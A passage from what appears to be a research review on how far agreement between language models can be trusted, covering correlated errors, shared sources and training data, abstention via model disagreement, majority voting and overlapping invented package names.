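effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this measure, the ten judges in the main test of *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, with a correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At the correlation of 0.591 for numerical estimates, 30 answers are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones, and a thousand would be equivalent to less than 1.7.

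Choosing models from different families helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues express the share of false claims that two models both accept as:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims. With error rates of 10% and 5%, false agreement is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% if the better model's errors are all shared. When the team used probes to read the models' verdicts from their activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. False agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. Much of it comes from the error rates themselves, so a more accurate second model may help more than a less similar one.

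Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose which models to combine. They compared how 38 models construct replies to open-ended prompts, measuring similarity by how well two models' texts compress together. Pairs with less similar texts shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the association was modest. When a group of five gave an answer only if at least three models agreed, groups chosen for less similar texts gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups.

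### Why the errors match

The most direct evidence comes from *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which gave three vendors' models the same consistently false passages. The models' agreement was 0.96, and they were wrong 99% of the time. Agreement among models that read the same text shows that the text is consistent, not that it is true. *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting* (2026) proposes a system in which every voter reads the same documents, so voting can correct a misreading but is unlikely to expose a false source.

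However, commercial search products seldom cite the same pages. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared pairs of AI search engines on identical prompts, and 84.9% of the pairs had no cited page in common. Different pages can still repeat the same claim, and engines often draw on the same sites. In *Answer Bubbles* (2026), Wikipedia was the most cited site for ordinary Google search, Google's AI summaries and ChatGPT's search alike.

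A popular misconception could also lead models to the same wrong answer without any search. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is consistent with a shared misconception, but the paper did not trace the wrong answers to particular texts.

Overlapping training data is also a plausible cause of shared wrong answers, since developers all draw on the public internet, but none of these studies varied the overlap to test its effect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers it as one explanation for the correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Events themselves probably account for part of these correlations, because a surprising outcome makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction.

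The fourth possible cause is training on other models' outputs, which these studies also did not test. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. They knew of no public link between the two. One model might have been trained on the other's outputs, or both might derive from the same model. The effect of a shared architecture is easier to explain, because many models on Hugging Face are adapted versions of others.

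### Disagreement as a reason to abstain

*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced two ways for a model to use other models when deciding whether to abstain. In COOPERATE, reviewers comment on the proposed answer and a judge accepts or rejects it. The reviewers can be other models or the same model primed with knowledge of different fields. In COMPETE, other models write passages that support alternative answers. The original model answers again after reading each passage, and it abstains if its answer changes in most cases.

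Feng and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT, all since superseded, on four tasks. One of the two methods gave the most reliable answers in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and task. But COMPETE can withhold a large share of answers. With ChatGPT on a general-knowledge test, 94.7% of the answers it let through were right, but the scores imply that it answered only about 34% of the questions. It withheld right answers to another 38%.

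They also used abstention to control retrieval. Mistral-7B first answered without documents, and the system searched only if the model abstained. If the model abstained again with the retrieved text, the system treated the search as a failure. This reduced wrong answers by 21% to 57% compared with never searching or always searching.

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes a retrieval system in which a language model and a smaller classifier each judge a scientific claim against the retrieved evidence. If their verdicts differ, the system returns "Not Enough Evidence". That label can mislead a reader, because the evidence may be sufficient and one of the two models may have misread it.

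*How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable agreement between models is when they read the same documents. Four leading models from early 2026 extracted 22 details from each of 91 papers on AI in brain imaging, and experts supplied the reference answers. The table shows how often the most common answer was right, first by exact wording and then by meaning.

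| Models' answers | Items | Right: exact wording | Right: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 910 | 85.8% | 95.3% |
| Three the same | 330 | 52.7% | 72.7% |
| Two the same, the others different | 321 | 29.6% | 72.0% |

For simple details, unanimous answers matched the experts' wording 96.6% of the time. For details that require judgment about a paper's methods, the four models gave a unanimous answer on only 21 of more than 600 items, and 8 of those 21 answers matched.

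All four answers were different on another 345 items, but at least one had the right meaning in 96.2% of them. Many of these answers must have differed only in wording, because each model was right in meaning on more than 80% of all items. Sanlier and colleagues recommend sending such items to a human expert, who can usually find the right answer among the four.

Agreement between models is good evidence for a plainly stated fact if the source is reliable. On a question of interpretation, it may show only that the models tend to interpret sources the same way. Disagreement is a reason to check the sources, but it doesn't show that the sources leave the question unsettled. The models may have used different documents or understood the question differently, and one of them may well be right.

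A majority vote can discard that right answer. On the Colombian law questions, at least one model was right 98.4% of the time and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time, but a vote among 15 models was right only 84.3% of the time. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a system on graded examples to choose among three models' answers, and it beat a majority vote by 8.1 percentage points on small test sets. This approach requires graded examples, which a reader with a new question doesn't have.

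Models can be checked for contradictions without grading their answers. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to two models separately, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, but the check misses the error if both accept only the false claim.

### From multiple choice to lists

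Multiple choice can hide errors that models share, because one model in a large pool will often pick the right option, if only by luck. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a pool of models graduate-level science questions without the answer options. On 12.7% of the questions, all the models were wrong. Choosing among the models' answers, by vote or any other method, can't produce a correct answer to those questions.

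Models are less likely to give the same wrong answer when they write a list than when they choose from fixed options. Two models choosing among three wrong options will often pick the same one by chance, but a list could include any of countless wrong items. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) collected the names of nonexistent software packages that models produced when writing code. For the average pair of models, about 22% of their combined invented names came from both. An item that appears on two lists is therefore less likely to be invented than one that appears on a single list.

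Different models are more likely to invent the same answer for some kinds of item than for others. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of code in the programming language Rust, reports that 55% of the invented module names appeared in more than one model's output, compared with 25% of the other invented items. Keeping only the items that two models agree on would remove many inventions, but it would also remove every correct item that only one of them found.

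Comparing lists is least useful for finding omissions. Models can add many different wrong items, so these additions may show up as disagreement, but a correct item missing from both lists produces none. The two superconductivity systems with the same curated papers missed the same seven lines of evidence, so a newcomer comparing their answers would have had no sign that those seven existed.
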